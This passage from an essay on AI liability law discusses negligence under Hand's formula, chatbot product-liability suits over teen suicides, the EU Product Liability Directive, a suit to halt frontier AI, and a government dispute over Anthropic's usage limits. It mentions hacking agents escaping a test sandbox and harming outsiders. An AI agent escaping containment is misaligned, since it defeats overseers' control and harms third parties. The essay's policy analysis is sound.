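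If that argument fails, Europe's strongest power will not cover the stage at which the agents escaped. Even if it succeeds, officials cannot withdraw a model that is not on sale. A fine or an order to improve risk assessments would be more practical. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a penalty could also start a trade dispute.

### When a company owes a precaution

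A person harmed by AI can sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its loss. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner owes a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the probability, *P* becomes the size of the reduction.

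Suppose a company plans to test hacking agents in a sandbox that shares equipment with the rest of its network. There is a 5% chance that an agent escapes and does $20 million of damage to outsiders. A separate network would cost $300,000 and cut the chance to 1%. It would prevent 0.04 × $20 million, or $800,000, of expected harm, so the company is negligent if it doesn't build one. If the separate network only cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would prevent $80,000 of expected harm, and the company could reasonably refuse to build it.

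Whether a company was careful enough depends on the probability of harm, which nobody can calculate well for AI agents, but courts can decide without an exact figure. American judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and lawyers can point to what the company knew. If staff had seen warning signs for weeks, as August reported of OpenAI, a jury would be unlikely to accept a very low estimate of the risk.

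Hand also wrote the 1932 decision in the *T.J. Hooper* case, about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had one at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard. Under the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a weak safety framework by pointing out that its rivals' frameworks were just as weak.

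People harmed by AI may struggle to show which company's model harmed them, or that better precautions would have prevented the harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators.

### Is a chatbot a defective product?

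American law also lets people sue over defective products, often without proving that the maker was careless. Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, which usually means that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

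The first test suits a ladder that collapses, because everybody knows what a ladder should do, but few people have settled expectations of a chatbot that talks to a teenager for months. The second test applies something like Hand's formula to the design. A jury could ask whether ending conversations about self-harm, or alerting a parent, would have prevented enough harm to outweigh the expense and the loss of privacy and usefulness. In California, once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

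Megan Garcia brought one of the first such cases in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot made by Character.AI, whose bots play fictional characters. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

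The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI responded that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed that November, four of them over suicides.

These cases helped change products before any verdict, though too late to protect the children whose parents sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the changes.

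The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the case.

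Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or loss of personal data. Hugging Face could not use it, nor could applicants passed over by a biased housing chatbot. The directive helps most with the kind of injury the American families allege.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to halt frontier AI development before a catastrophe. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

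Those laws let a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice even if nobody has claimed damages. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice, which may help the nonprofits.

Having warned that their products might kill everyone, the companies can hardly argue that the danger is imaginary, but their warnings do not prove that a halt would reduce it. A judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and what evidence would justify lifting the ban, and the order would not bind developers abroad. Judges usually leave choices of that size to legislatures. The suit's best chance may be to force the companies to disclose internal documents about the risk.

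### When the government wanted fewer limits

In all these cases a public body might demand more caution than a company wants, but in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company wanted more caution than the government did. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

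Courts have split over whether the US government can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

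The government has a serious argument. Elected leaders, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters for how the armed forces operate, and a commander cannot rely on a system whose maker might change its behaviour. But a maker may know better than its customer where a product is unreliable, and drug companies and aircraft makers routinely state limits on use. Anthropic could decline to sell without restrictions, but the designation made that choice costly.

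The dispute complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's demand that democratic institutions decide how much risk to accept, because here an elected government did decide, and it objected to a developer's safeguards.

### Should anyone be able to block a release?

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $5 billion on a precaution that would remove the danger, even though the precaution would be worth four times its cost to society. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that this is a reason to regulate in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. He also argued that lawsuits work better when companies understand their risks better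 than officials do, as AI companies often do.

Officials with the power to block a model could wrongly hold back its medical uses and its help in repairing software. They could also use the power for political ends. In the Pentagon dispute, the government penalised a developer for limiting how its models could be used. A government willing to do that could also threaten to suspend the developer's models. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, short deadlines and court review would restrain a Commerce Secretary who tried this, though even 45 days could badly damage a company.

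The other main design is compulsory testing before release. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before deploying them. Biometric Update reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Under this design the developer must produce evidence first, whereas under an emergency power the government must prove danger, often with evidence that the developer holds.

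For now, an emergency power is easier to justify than compulsory testing, because nobody has agreed what score a model should need to pass. It can also cover internal tests. It works only if somebody reports the danger in time, so the verifiers' access and the 72-hour deadlines matter as much as the power. An order to suspend a model would come too late if the model did irreversible harm without warning. Compulsory testing could prevent that harm if the tests detected the danger before the company began using the model internally.
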